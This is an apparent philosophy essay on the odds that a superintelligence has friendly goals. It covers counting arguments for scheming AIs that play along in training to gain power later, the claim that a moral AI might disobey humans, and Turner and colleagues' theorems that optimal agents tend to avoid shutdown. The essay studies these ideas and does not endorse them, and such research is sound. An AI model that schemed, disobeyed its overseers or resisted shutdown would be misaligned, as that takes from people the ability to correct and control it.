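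The restriction also settles some cases where both lists look natural. For example, Sue drives 100 miles, and the trip takes her between one and two hours. If every duration is equally likely, the probability that she took less than an hour and a half is 1/2. If every speed between 50 and 100 miles an hour is equally likely, the probability is 2/3, because she would have to average more than 66.7 miles an hour. Huemer chooses 2/3 because her speed explains how long she took.

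Under Huemer's rule, we shouldn't apply indifference to the two-item list, because whether an AI is friendly depends on what in particular it wants, much as whether the brain is in pain depends on its physical state. We shouldn't apply it to a list of goals either, because goals also have causes. Developers choose data and tasks, and training adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Any goals the AI ends up with come from this process. So we should apply indifference to the causes of an AI's goals, but we already know something about many of those causes, since people chose them.

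Huemer admits that the rule leaves some probabilities undetermined, because sometimes neither list explains the other. Smithson, in *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*, argues that the problem goes further. Huemer had hoped to show why the past is a guide to the future. Suppose an unfamiliar process produces either A or B each time, and has produced A the first *i* times. If every sequence of As and Bs was equally probable beforehand, the probability of another A is still 1/2, however long the run. If instead every possible chance of producing A, from 0 to 1, was equally probable, the probability of another A is (*i* + 1)/(*i* + 2), which is 99 per cent after 98 As. Huemer prefers the second calculation because the chance explains the sequence.

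Smithson replies that we could add another hypothesis, on which the process has had a constant chance of producing A until now and will never produce it again. An AI that behaves well in every test and then stops behaving well would fit this pattern. The new hypothesis fits the record as well as one on which the chance stays constant. If the two start out equally probable, the probability of another A approaches 1/2 as the run of As grows. So the same principle can support learning from experience or undermine it, even after we have chosen a level of explanation.

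Smithson's second objection is that counting possibilities is obviously no way to settle what the laws of nature are like. If we spread probability evenly over the most specific laws we can describe, laws that involve chance get a probability of 1 and deterministic laws get 0, because there are so many more laws that involve chance. Anyone who wants to settle what AIs will be like by counting goals has to explain why counting works better for AIs.

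### How indifference helps both the sceptic and the pessimist

If we treat possible goals as equally likely because we don't know which ones a superintelligence would have, our conclusion depends on how we list them. A sceptic who thinks nothing can be said about its goals uses a short list, on which "friendly" and "hostile" are equally likely and cancel. A pessimist uses a long list of goals, only a tiny minority of them friendly, and concludes that a superintelligence would probably be unfriendly.

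The two sides disagree less about mirror hypotheses than it seems. On the pessimist's long list of possible goals, maximising and minimising paperclips are still equally probable, and so are making people flourish and making them suffer. Formal models that represent ignorance by permuting, or reshuffling, which outcome gets which value treat goals in a similarly even way. The long list adds a huge number of goals that have nothing to do with people, so counting goals gives no reason to expect an AI that hates us. To get from "most goals are indifferent to people" to "most AIs would be dangerous", the pessimist also needs instrumental convergence, or some other reason why an AI that cared only about sand would harm anyone.

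### Carlsmith's counting arguments

The best-known recent argument of this kind is in *Scheming AIs* (2023), where the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks the narrower question of whether training might produce an AI that performs well in training in order to gain power later. He calls such an AI a schemer.

Developers usually train a network by *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD). They score its output on a task, change its parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the score, and repeat this many times. Suppose they reward an AI for collecting gold coins. It might score well because it wants the coins, something that almost always comes with them, or the reward itself. It could also be a schemer that wants paperclips, more decimals of pi, or almost anything else that takes a long time to get. A schemer collects the coins so that training won't change its real goal before it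 has the power to pursue it.

What Carlsmith calls the *strict counting argument* then runs:

1. A non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well in training.
2. A schemer can score well with a very wide range of goals, provided that scheming is a good way to achieve them.
3. So there are more possible schemers that score well than non-schemers that do.
4. So, other things being equal, we should expect SGD to produce a schemer.

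The strict argument is better than the crude argument that most goals are unfriendly, so a friendly AI must be hard to build. Carlsmith compares the crude argument to saying that nobody will ever build a car, because most arrangements of car parts aren't cars. The strict argument counts only the AIs that would survive the developers' selection.

Even so, Carlsmith doesn't endorse the move from step 3 to step 4. The inference would hold if SGD were equally likely to land on each of the high-scoring AIs, but schemers and non-schemers differ in ways that could affect how easily SGD finds them. Similarly, if Bob prefers Mexican food, he may well eat at a Mexican restaurant even in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one.

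Carlsmith also shows that a lopsided count might matter little. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) schemer-like goals for every goal of another kind. If each step of training can halve the number of goals that remain possible, 100 steps are enough to overcome those odds, and a large training run may have more than a million. This is reassuring only if something in training works against schemers. Reward alone may not, since schemers score well too, but Carlsmith thinks the extra reasoning that scheming requires could be a real handicap.

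The argument that persuades Carlsmith is what he calls the *hazy counting argument*. There seem to be many ways for an AI to end up scheming and still score well in training, so the possibility of scheming deserves substantial weight unless we have a strong reason to think training won't produce a schemer. The number of goals still matters in this argument. An AI might also play along in training because it wants the laboratory's staff to get pay rises, but Carlsmith gives that possibility little weight because hardly any goals would lead an AI to play along for that reason.

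He calls the hazy argument "unprincipled and informal", and wonders in a note whether it persuades him partly because people around him take scheming so seriously. He puts the overall probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for an AI that is somewhat better than humans, has coherent goals, understands its own situation, and was trained by standard methods on varied, long real-world tasks. That estimate also reflects considerations other than counting.

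### The parody about memorising

Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in February 2024 with *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay from the AI Optimists blog. Their main argument is a parody. A network *overfits* when it fits the examples it trained on but does badly on new ones. There are more ways to overfit than to get new examples right, because a network that overfits can do almost anything with new examples, while one that gets them right has to behave in a fairly specific way. By the logic of a counting argument, we should therefore expect SGD to produce networks that overfit.

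They give the example of a network that learns to add two whole numbers between 0 and 9,999. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999 to the power of 100,000,000 ways to assign a sum to every pair. The network trains on 992 problems, which don't determine the answers to the more than 99.9 million others. Of all the assignments that get the 992 right, the share that also get most of the others right is too small for ordinary high-precision software to compute. Yet networks trained on this problem learn to solve new cases, and wider networks usually do better than narrow ones, although they can represent more wrong assignments.

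Neural networks can fit their training data and fail on everything else. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do this and found many of them close to good networks in the space of parameters. In one example, ordinary training produced a network that was right 98.5 per cent of the time on new data, while the bad networks nearby scored less than 53 per cent, when guessing would score 50. This is evidence against one possible defence of counting, that networks can't represent most of the wrong assignments.

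Belrose and Pope reject the principle of indifference. They argue that it seems to work for dice only because manufacturers make dice that land on each face equally often. A falling die could come to rest at any angle, but it almost never balances on a corner. They conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

Belrose and Pope also consider whether Huemer's restriction could allow counting goals while ruling out counting behaviours. It might if an AI's goal explained its behaviour, as the marble explained the lamp. They don't accept Huemer's view, but they argue that it wouldn't help anyway, because a goal is just a label that people put on a pattern of behaviour. Carlsmith finds this hard to reconcile with ordinary planning. If he buys a flight to New York, his wanting to go there is part of the explanation, and an AI that plans in a similar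 way has goals in a similar sense. He seems right, but this doesn't justify counting goals. Even if goals explain behaviour, training explains goals, so Huemer's rule would have us look at training instead.

### What the parody shows

Carlsmith agrees that hazy counting would have led people to give overfitting a lot of weight before anyone had run the experiments, and he thinks that would have been reasonable. Suppose all we know is that Bob ate out on Saturday in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian. Carlsmith would give a high probability to Bob having eaten at a Chinese restaurant, although he concedes that the answer can depend on how we divide up the possibilities. Now we learn that Bob went golfing last week, in a town with a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses. Counting would have wrongly favored the cinema, but it isn't clear that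 this should change our estimate of where he ate.

He also asks what should replace the principle. If we know only that one of the thousand people in a town is the murderer, it seems right to give each of them a probability of about one in a thousand, even though the town, unlike a die, wasn't designed to make each outcome equally likely. Belrose and Pope need to explain why equal probabilities are sensible there but not for an AI's goals.

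The comparison with Bob's golf makes the counting argument look a little stronger than it is. Bob's taste in sport has little to do with his taste in food, but the same training process determines both how a network handles new problems and what goals it acquires. A network's success with new problems is therefore at least some evidence about its goals. Carlsmith allows for this. If we had seen Bob walk past dozens of Chinese restaurants in another city to find a Mexican one, we would expect him to do it again. We then need to know what kind of network SGD favours, and whether schemers are of that kind. SGD evidently favours networks that continue to succeed on new problems, but a schemer can do that too. It can add four-digit numbers as well as any other AI, and it pursues the same hidden goal before and after training.

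Another reply is that Belrose and Pope counted the wrong things. They counted *functions*, or complete assignments of answers to questions, but many different settings of a network can produce the same function. Suppose programs are 20 binary digits long. Writing out the training answers one by one takes 15 digits and leaves 5 free, so 2⁵ = 32 programs do it. A rule that covers the training answers and all the new cases takes only 5 digits and leaves 15 free, so 2¹⁵ = 32,768 programs contain it. Counting programs therefore favors the rule by 1,024 to one and doesn't lead to the parody's false conclusion.

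After GPT-5 came out in 2025, readers took this up again in comments under the AI Optimists essay. One argued that counting and simplicity amount to the same thing, since a short specification leaves more digits free to take any value. Another asked what counting then adds to the argument. Most lottery tickets lose, but this makes a given ticket likely to lose only because every ticket has the same chance of winning. If a coin lands heads 600 times out of 1,000, we can be confident that its chance of heads is near 0.6, even though nearly all the possible values lie elsewhere.

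If we weight goals by how simple they are for a network to represent, the likelihood of a kind of goal depends on the total weight of the goals of that kind, and those weights are hard to find out. A schemer, meaning an AI that pretends to share its overseers' goals, might have a very simple final goal, but it also has to keep track of what its overseers want to see and when it could safely stop pretending. Nobody can yet calculate what share of a large network's possible settings would make it a schemer, or how closely the chance of SGD producing one matches that share.

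So the parody seriously weakens the strict argument, but the essay's title is too strong. If scheming would serve a very wide range of goals, an AI could come to scheme in many different ways, and someone who thinks it won't has to rule out all of them. That is some evidence for scheming, but not enough to support a figure like 99 per cent.

### Most possible animals have no legs

Some defenders of counting accept the lesson of Bertrand's chord, that there may be no uniquely correct way to divide up the possible goals, but think it doesn't help the optimist. They say friendly goals will be rare on almost any division that wasn't chosen to favour them. For example, if a gigantic network's parameters were set at random, a few settings might make it a superintelligence, and only a tiny fraction of those would make it care about people.

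Saying "almost any division" means counting divisions, which requires a measure just as the original count did. The reply still has force, because only a peculiar way of listing goals would make half of them friendly, or half of them about sand.

The more important objection is that a result can be common even if few of the possibilities would produce it. Of all the DNA sequences that could grow into an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, probably the vast majority would grow into something without legs, such as a shapeless mass of brain tissue. Yet dogs, crows and people all have legs, because legs help animals survive and reproduce, so evolution often produces them. Belrose suggests that values might converge in a similar way when AIs train on similar data.

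Friendliness may be harder to select for than legs, because an AI that only seems friendly may get the same reward as one that is, while an animal that only seems to have legs can't outrun a predator. The example of legs shows only that counting possible goals doesn't tell us how likely a trained AI is to be friendly. A person could consistently believe that a random superintelligence has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of being friendly and that a trained one has an even chance. That person would disagree with a pessimist only about training.

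### What does ignorance license?

Equal odds are reasonable when swapping the names of the possibilities would leave everything we know unchanged. This is true of any two of the thousand townspeople in the murder case, and of the paperclip maximiser and minimiser, at least if nobody is trying to build either. It isn't true of friendly and hostile AIs, because companies try to build AIs that people will like, and hardly anyone is trying to build one that hates people. These efforts may matter less than the companies hope, but since we know about them, we can't derive a 50 per cent chance of friendliness from ignorance alone.

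A single probability may be the wrong way to express ignorance when the possibilities aren't interchangeable. Someone who knows nothing about an AI's goals has no reason to think a friendly AI more or less likely than a hostile one, an indifferent one, or one that is either hostile or indifferent. Probabilities can't reflect all three judgments, because if friendly, hostile and indifferent AIs are equally probable, an AI that is either hostile or indifferent must be twice as probable as a friendly one.

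Some philosophers therefore use *imprecise* credences, which are ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose someone's credence that an AI will be friendly ranges from 0.1 to 0.6. A bet that wins a dollar if the AI is friendly and loses a dollar otherwise has an expected value somewhere between −80 cents and +20 cents, so the range doesn't settle whether to take it. But a bet that wins a billion dollars if the AI is friendly and loses one cent otherwise is good at every point in the range. So imprecise credences can still settle some decisions.

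The range still needs a basis. It can't include every value between 0 and 1, because then no ordinary evidence would narrow it. The design notes in the laboratory example, with their likelihood ratio of 3, raise a credence of 0.25 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.75, and 0.75 to 0.9. But the range still runs from 0 to 1. To start with a narrower range, we have to know something about how AIs get their goals.

The remaining option is to look for the process that produces the outcome. We would answer Bertrand's question by finding out whether someone had chosen the chord by spinning a pointer or throwing a dart. For an AI, we would need to know which behaviour its developers reward, which goals a network learns most easily, and whether scheming puts the AI at a disadvantage during training. Carlsmith and his critics agree that such evidence matters. Carlsmith says he is happy to focus less on counting arguments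 if there is good evidence that SGD disfavours schemers.

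## Does greater intelligence favour good goals over bad ones?

Even if we have no idea how a superintelligence will get its goals, we know it will be extremely intelligent. If intelligence tends to lead to good goals, a friendly superintelligence is more probable than a hostile one, and the symmetry objection fails for that pair. Some theists hold a similar view about God. According to Murphy's *God is Not Best-Acting* (2022), the philosopher Richard Swinburne thinks that an all-knowing, all-powerful being would be fully motivated to act morally.

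### From moral truth to moral action

The argument about AI has three premises:

1. There are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks. This view is *moral realism*.
2. A superintelligence would know these truths. This requires that moral truths are knowable, which moral sceptics deny.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. This view is *moral internalism*, and its opponents are externalists.

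The philosopher Leonard Dung takes this combination from the mathematician Olle Häggström in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*. Without the third premise, an AI might know that killing people is wrong in the way it knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and still kill them.

In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers cited by Dung, about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both. The real share is probably lower, since Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists.

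An online essay, *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, defends a more modest version. It argues that intelligent agents tend to have truer beliefs, so if there are moral truths, they will tend to have truer moral beliefs. Believing that something is wrong is a strong reason not to do it, so superintelligences are likely to be moral, though other motives could outweigh the moral one. A commenter replied that each step describes only a tendency, and that a few tendencies of unknown strength don't show that the conclusion is likely. That seems right, but if a friendly AI and a hostile one were otherwise equally likely, even a slight tendency would make the friendly one more likely.

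Intelligence may also be linked to good goals in a way that doesn't depend on internalism. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethical considerations depend on each other. If so, an AI that developed very high general intelligence would normally develop moral sensitivity too, and it would be hard to remove one without damaging the other.

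### What would a superintelligence have to know?

Dung's main reply to the three-premise argument concerns people who understand morality but don't care about it. A professor of ethics might write excellent papers and give sound advice, yet have no inclination to follow it. Internalists don't deny that such a person could exist, but they say the professor isn't sincerely judging anything to be wrong and is only using the word "wrong" as other people use it. Dung doesn't find this comforting, because if a superintelligence announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalism would imply only that it hadn't made a genuine moral judgement.

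The argument uses "know" in two senses. If knowing the moral truths means giving the right answers to moral questions, a superintelligence would probably know them, but the professor shows that such knowledge needn't motivate. If knowing a moral truth includes being moved by it, the third premise holds, but the second may not, because intelligence may not be enough for that kind of knowledge.

A defender can answer that the professor is missing something real, and that a superintelligence would miss very little. Bostrom replies that an agent could be superb at prediction and planning but lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral facts fully. *The domain of orthogonality*, another online essay, argues that this reply applies to fewer cases than it seems to. An AI that wanted to turn people into paperclips would have to predict how they would resist, which would require understanding the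 morals that guide them. If those morals are truths that motivate anyone who understands them, they would motivate the AI too. The essay makes an exception for an AI so powerful that nothing people did could affect its plans.

A larger gap in this argument is that predicting people requires knowing what they *believe* is right. An atheist can predict when a devout neighbour will fast without believing that anyone ought to. An AI could likewise predict human behaviour even if it grasped no moral truths.

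A superintelligence might reconsider its goals. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that an AI intelligent enough to threaten humanity would also be able to reflect on what it wanted. Dung accepts this but doubts that the AI would have a motive to change its goals, for the same reason that a paperclip maximiser would resist becoming a minimiser.

People do change their goals. Dung suggests that their truly final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they don't revise. This seems strained, since people also give up ambitions and loyalties they once held for their own sake. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, make a better point against Müller and Cannon, that some people in history threatened large parts of humanity without ever examining themselves in this way. In any case, a friendly AI would have as much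 reason to keep its goals as a hostile one, so Dung's point gives no reason to expect either.

### Would a moral AI be good for us?

If all three premises are true, the AI will do what is right, but that may not be what people want. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) argues that if moral realism is true, there is "a decent chance" that humans and AIs will come to share moral values. But she points out that recognising an obligation doesn't force anyone to fulfil it. She also thinks a moral AI would be obliged to disobey us if it found that our values were mistaken. Dung allows that a moral superintelligence might cause human extinction if that were morally good, though he adds that we probably shouldn't resist in that case.

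Better reasoning may not lead everyone to the same moral views. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who set off from the same spot must still be close together after ten metres, but after a hundred miles they could be very far apart. Forethought argues that, similarly, people with superintelligent advisers might still disagree about ethics even if none of them made factual or logical mistakes. The same could be true of the AIs, since intelligence removes errors but may not determine which moral assumptions a reasoner starts from.

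### Petersen's paperclip maximiser

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) tries to show that intelligence leads to ethics, without assuming moral realism or internalism. His argument starts from how hard it is to say exactly what a goal is.

The goal "maximise paperclips" doesn't specify whether to count staples, paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips that could never hold any paper because the AI had turned all the paper into paperclips. Nobody could settle every such question in advance, so Petersen concludes that a superintelligence would have to learn what its goal was. This is puzzling, because learning requires some standard of success. If the AI revises its goal to meet a deeper standard, that standard seems to have been its real final goal, and if it has no deeper standard, the change looks arbitrary.

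Petersen answers that the AI can aim for *coherence*, meaning that its beliefs and possible goals fit together and support each other. Coherence is definite enough to guide reasoning. For instance, an AI that both required and prohibited very small paperclips would have to resolve the conflict. But coherence is too formal to count as a goal itself.

Petersen then argues that coherence requires cooperation with one's future self. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a *future* Tuesday. Bostrom says that such a man could still be highly intelligent. Petersen borrows a version from the philosopher Sharon Street, in which a woman named Hortense books painful operations for Tuesdays to save money on anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she hires thugs to drag her to the hospital.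 Petersen thinks that an agent that plans well can't work against itself in this way.

Software can copy and rewrite itself, so an AI would find no sharp line between its future self and a separate successor that continued its project. Petersen argues that it would also find no sharp line between itself and the people who gave it the project. An AI told to make paperclips, for example, would work out its goal by asking why those people wanted them, and would conclude that they wanted useful ones. If its designer was a mad scientist bent on revenge, it would look further, to the people she got her own goals from, and eventually to everyone. Petersen says that making all those goals cohere is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

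The argument is weakest in its step from an AI's successors back to its designers. An AI has a reason to care what its successors want, because they will affect whether it gets what it wants now. Its designers' wishes affect that only if it is already trying to do what they meant. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. Coherence alone gives this Caligula no reason to consult anyone. Petersen also admits that his argument doesn't cover a goal simple enough to specify completely, such as making as many objects as possible of a certain alloy and shape. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent.

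Even so, the same argument is hard to make for bad goals. Suppose an AI has the vague goal of making people suffer. If it works out the details by asking what its designers and everyone else want, it will find that hardly anyone wants general misery. But this asymmetry between good and bad goals comes from what people want, and intelligence only helps the AI find that out. Whether an AI would pick up good goals by learning from human data is a separate question.

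### Three readings of the orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the usual reply to all these arguments. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that people use its name for claims of very different strength. For the symmetry objection, three readings matter:

- *Possibility*: a superintelligence could have almost any final goal.
- *Equal probability*: a superintelligence is about as likely to have one final goal as another.
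- *Independence*: learning that an agent is highly intelligent gives no evidence about its final goals.

If a superintelligence could have almost any goal, then for each hypothesis about what it would want, the opposite hypothesis is also possible. The symmetry objection needs the two to be equally likely, which doesn't follow from both being possible. Similarly, being very tall rules out hardly any occupation, but a very tall person is still much more likely to be a basketball player than a jockey.

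The objection depends on friendly and hostile goals being equally probable. The equal-probability reading provides that premise, but the independence reading only removes one possible asymmetry, by making friendly and hostile agents equally likely to be superintelligent. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the two kinds of goal are equally probable only if they were already, and prior odds of 3 to 1 in favour of a friendly agent would stay at 3 to 1.

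People do confuse these claims. In an informal poll for the essay, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to imply little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose options about possibility. The samples are tiny, and some people in the first poll may have meant only that neither intelligence nor goals logically implies the other. But scholars also switch between the readings. Tarsney first describes the thesis as the claim that there is "no intrinsic relationship" between intelligence and final goals, and then as the claim that intelligence "doesn't guarantee" any particular ones.

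### What the usual arguments establish

Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* gives the fullest defence of orthogonality. He sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be stupid, and goals too complicated for any agent to use. He then argues that if one of the remaining goals were impossible for an intelligent agent to have, a society desperate to build an efficient machine with that goal would have to fail, even with vast resources and a million years to try.

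Armstrong also describes ways to build such machines. One is to start with an *oracle*, a superintelligence that only answers questions accurately, and attach it to a human-level AI with whatever goal we like. The AI asks the oracle what each possible action would lead to and chooses the one that best serves its goal. If superintelligence were possible only with good goals, nobody could build an oracle and use it in this way. He also imagines an *anti-agent*, whose only goal is to frustrate everything a particular agent wants. An anti-agent aimed at a friendly AI would have nearly the opposite goals.

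These are good arguments that such agents are possible, but they don't show how likely they are. Nobody has to build the anti-agent, and most developers wouldn't want to. Armstrong also claims that intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on goals, which could mean either that it rules out few goals or that it makes few goals more likely. His arguments support only the first reading. He opens his paper with a list of brilliant scientists, from the humane Darwin to the vindictive Newton. The list shows that intelligence doesn't guarantee goodness, but not that the two are unrelated.

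Bostrom points out that his thesis doesn't depend on David Hume's view that beliefs alone never motivate anyone. Even if moral beliefs do motivate, an agent might have a desire strong enough to override them, or might be highly intelligent without forming them. Its mind might also be so alien that it has nothing much like beliefs or desires. These are all ways a superintelligence could be bad, but they don't show how often superintelligences would turn out that way.

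Dung offers some evidence from existing machines against the idea that every kind of skill brings good goals. Developers can train an AI to be excellent at earning almost any kind of reward, including a pointless one, and game-playing AIs have learned to move in circles indefinitely because doing so scored points. Skill without sensible aims is therefore more than a logical possibility, because it already exists in systems that people have built. Dung leaves open whether skill could still be combined with almost any goal in a system that could handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks.

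*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic for assuming an absolute separation between intelligence and values. But the scenario requires only one superintelligence that wants paperclips, and that could exist even if most superintelligences had better goals.

### How a one-in-five chance changes the odds

Nobody has to settle these debates to let them affect the odds. Suppose someone gives moral realism a credence of 0.65. If it is true, they give a credence of 0.9 to a superintelligence knowing the moral truths, and if it knows them, 0.35 to this making it friendly. Multiplying the three gives about 0.2 for the whole argument. If the argument fails, they think a friendly AI and a hostile one equally likely. The probability of a friendly AI is then

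0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

The probability of friendliness is 0.6, or odds of 3 to 2, even though this person thinks the argument is probably unsound. This assumes that the argument, if sound, guarantees friendliness. If moral knowledge would only raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.6, the overall probability is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.52.

A defender of symmetry could offer a mirror argument in the style of Collins's immoral rationalism, on which knowing that an act is wrong motivates an agent to do it. Write *c* for the credence that the original argument is sound and *d* for the credence that the mirror argument is. Both can't be sound, so the probability of a friendly AI is

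*c* + (1 − *c* − *d*)/2 = 0.5 + (*c* − *d*)/2.

The odds are even only if *c* and *d* are equal. It would be odd to give both arguments the same credence, since 41 per cent of metaethicists lean towards the view that moral judgements motivate people to do what is right, and hardly anyone defends the opposite view. If *d* is 0.02, the probability of a friendly AI is 0.59.

Suppose that if the moral argument fails, there is a 1 per cent chance of a friendly superintelligence, a 1 per cent chance of a hostile one, and a 98 per cent chance of one that doesn't care about people either way. With a credence of 0.2 in the moral argument and none in the opposite argument, the probabilities become 0.208 for friendly, 0.008 for hostile and 0.784 for indifferent. A friendly AI is then 26 times as probable as a hostile one, but an indifferent AI is still nearly four times as probable as a friendly one.

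## What can be predicted about an agent whose goals are unknown?

Even if the moral arguments fail and nobody has any idea what a superintelligence will want, we might still predict some of what it will do, since even a paperclip maximiser and a paperclip minimiser would have uses for the same resources. To find out how general this pattern is, philosophers and computer scientists have imagined agents with randomly chosen goals and worked out what they would probably do.

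### When every goal has an equal opponent

Sometimes nothing can be predicted. Suppose an agent must choose between outcome A and outcome B, and nothing further depends on its choice. It will choose the one it prefers, so an observer who thinks the two preferences equally likely has no basis for predicting its choice.

Gallow shows that risky choices can be just as unpredictable. His Proposition 1 is that for any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires make one act better and infinitely many make the other better. Suppose an agent will get sunshine with probability 0.7 if it goes south and 0.4 if it goes north. If it values sunshine at 10 and any other weather at 0, the expected values are 7 for south and 4 for north, so it goes south. If it values sunshine at 0 and other weather at 10, the expected values are 3 and 6, so it goes north. Any other pair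 of unequal numbers would also work, so there are infinitely many such desires on each side.

This doesn't yet show that the two sides are equally likely. Gallow gets that result, his Proposition 3, by making three assumptions about what an ignorant observer should believe:

- The observer expects every possible world to be worth the same to the agent on average.
- The observer thinks a world is as likely to be worth more than this average by any given amount as to be worth less by that amount.
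- Learning what one world is worth to the agent tells the observer nothing about what another is worth.

Every set of desires then has an equally likely mirror image, in which each value is the same distance from the average but on the opposite side. For example, the agent that loves sunshine and the agent that hates it are mirror images around an average of 5. One prefers south by 3, and the other prefers north by 3. Since every preference between two acts has an equally likely opposite, the agent is equally likely to prefer either act.

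Under these assumptions, the symmetry objection holds for any choice between two fixed acts, but it starts to fail when one act leaves the agent with a further choice.

### Three outcomes and six rankings

Suppose act 1 leads to outcome A, while act 2 lets the agent choose later between outcomes B and C. The agent loses nothing by waiting and knows that its preferences won't change. There are six ways to rank the three outcomes, and the table pairs each ranking with its reverse.

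| Ranking, best first | Choice | Reverse ranking | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | Act 1 | C, B, A | Act 2 |
| A, C, B | Act 1 | B, C, A | Act 2 |
| B, A, C | Act 2 | C, A, B | Act 2 |

The pairs in the top two rows cancel. In the bottom row A ranks second, and both agents choose act 2, one to get B and the other to get C. So four of the six rankings lead to act 2. If all six are equally likely, the probability of act 2 is 2/3, even though each outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite.

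Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple. They give the three endings utilities of 10, 5 and 0, where a utility is a number for how much the agent wants something. Four of the six ways to assign these numbers send Pac-Man right. They then consider an agent that tries to get as little utility as possible. This reverses every preference, but four of the six assignments still send Pac-Man right, because reversing all six rankings produces the same six in a different order.

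The effect grows with the number of options. Suppose act 2 lets the agent choose later among *n* outcomes instead of two. That makes *n* + 1 outcomes, and A is the best in 1/(*n* + 1) of the rankings. The agent chooses act 2 in the rest, so the probability of act 2 is *n*/(*n* + 1). This is 90 per cent for nine options and 99 per cent for ninety-nine.

We can get the same figure by pairing each ranking with its reverse. If A is at the top of one ranking, it is at the bottom of the other, and the two cancel. If A is anywhere in between, both rankings favour act 2. With one option on each side, A is always at the top or bottom, so every pair cancels. With two options against one, both rankings favour act 2 in a third of the pairs, and with ninety-nine against one, they do in 98 per cent.

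These figures depend on how we divide up the outcomes, for the same reason that the principle of indifference gave different answers for different lists of goals. If an agent doesn't care which fruit it eats, the cherry and the apple count as one outcome, and the odds return to even. The odds are uneven only if the later choice is between things the agent might value differently.

### Turner and colleagues' theorem

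An earlier paper, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), applies this reasoning to agents that act indefinitely. It uses a standard model called a Markov decision process, which has a finite number of states, such as positions in a building. Each action moves the agent to another state or keeps it where it is. A reward function gives every state a number. An optimal agent acts to collect as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards usually counting somewhat less than earlier ones.

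The observer knows the building but not the reward function. To represent this ignorance, Turner and colleagues take a reward function and consider every way of permuting its values among the states. Going right "tends to" be better than going left if, whichever reward function we start with, at least as many of its permutations favour right as favour left. The claim that most reward functions favour some action uses "most" in this sense, which counts every permutation equally and allows ties.

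We can picture their main example as a hall with two rooms. The agent can switch itself off, enter the left room or enter the right room, and it can never come back. Each room has two places to stand besides the doorway. On the right, the agent can stay in either place indefinitely. On the left, it can stay in one place, but whenever it steps into the other it has to step back on the next turn. Everything the agent can do on the left has a counterpart on the right, where it can also stay in the second place.

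Turner and colleagues prove that left can't win the vote. If a reward function favours left, swapping the rewards of the two rooms produces one that favours right, since the agent can do on the right whatever it would have done on the left. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so right gets at least one vote for every vote that left gets. Some functions also favour right both before and after the swap. For example, one such function gives a reward of 1 at the second place in each room and 0 everywhere else. An agent can collect that reward only every other turn on the left, but every turn on the right.

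Shutdown matters in this theorem because it leaves the agent with so few options. Turner and colleagues represent it as a state that leads only to itself. Suppose the agent cares about its long-run average reward. In the example, it can stay forever in any of four states: switched off, in one place on the left, or in either of two places on the right. If the rewards all differ, the off state has the highest reward in exactly a quarter of the permutations of the rewards, and in the other three-quarters the agent does better by staying on. Turner and colleagues show that Pac-Man similarly tends to avoid the ghost, since he can reach thousands of other endings if he survives.

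The theorem doesn't imply that any particular agent will resist shutdown. A designer could give the off state the highest reward, and the agent would then switch itself off. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good reward functions, so some permutations may be more likely than others. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) restates the model in plainer terms and objects that what would happen under permuted rewards is little evidence of what an actual agent will do.

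An action that leads to more power isn't always more likely to be optimal either. Turner and colleagues measure a state's power by the reward an optimal agent could expect to get from there, averaged over the reward functions it might have. If rewards are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the off state has a power of 1/2. A state that lets the agent choose between two places to stay has a power of 2/3 if the agent cares only about the long run, because the higher of two such rewards averages 2/3. But they describe an environment where one step leads to a power of 3/4 and another to a power of 2/3, and the step that leads to less power is twice as likely to be optimal, because the other step is a detour for most of the goals the agent might have.

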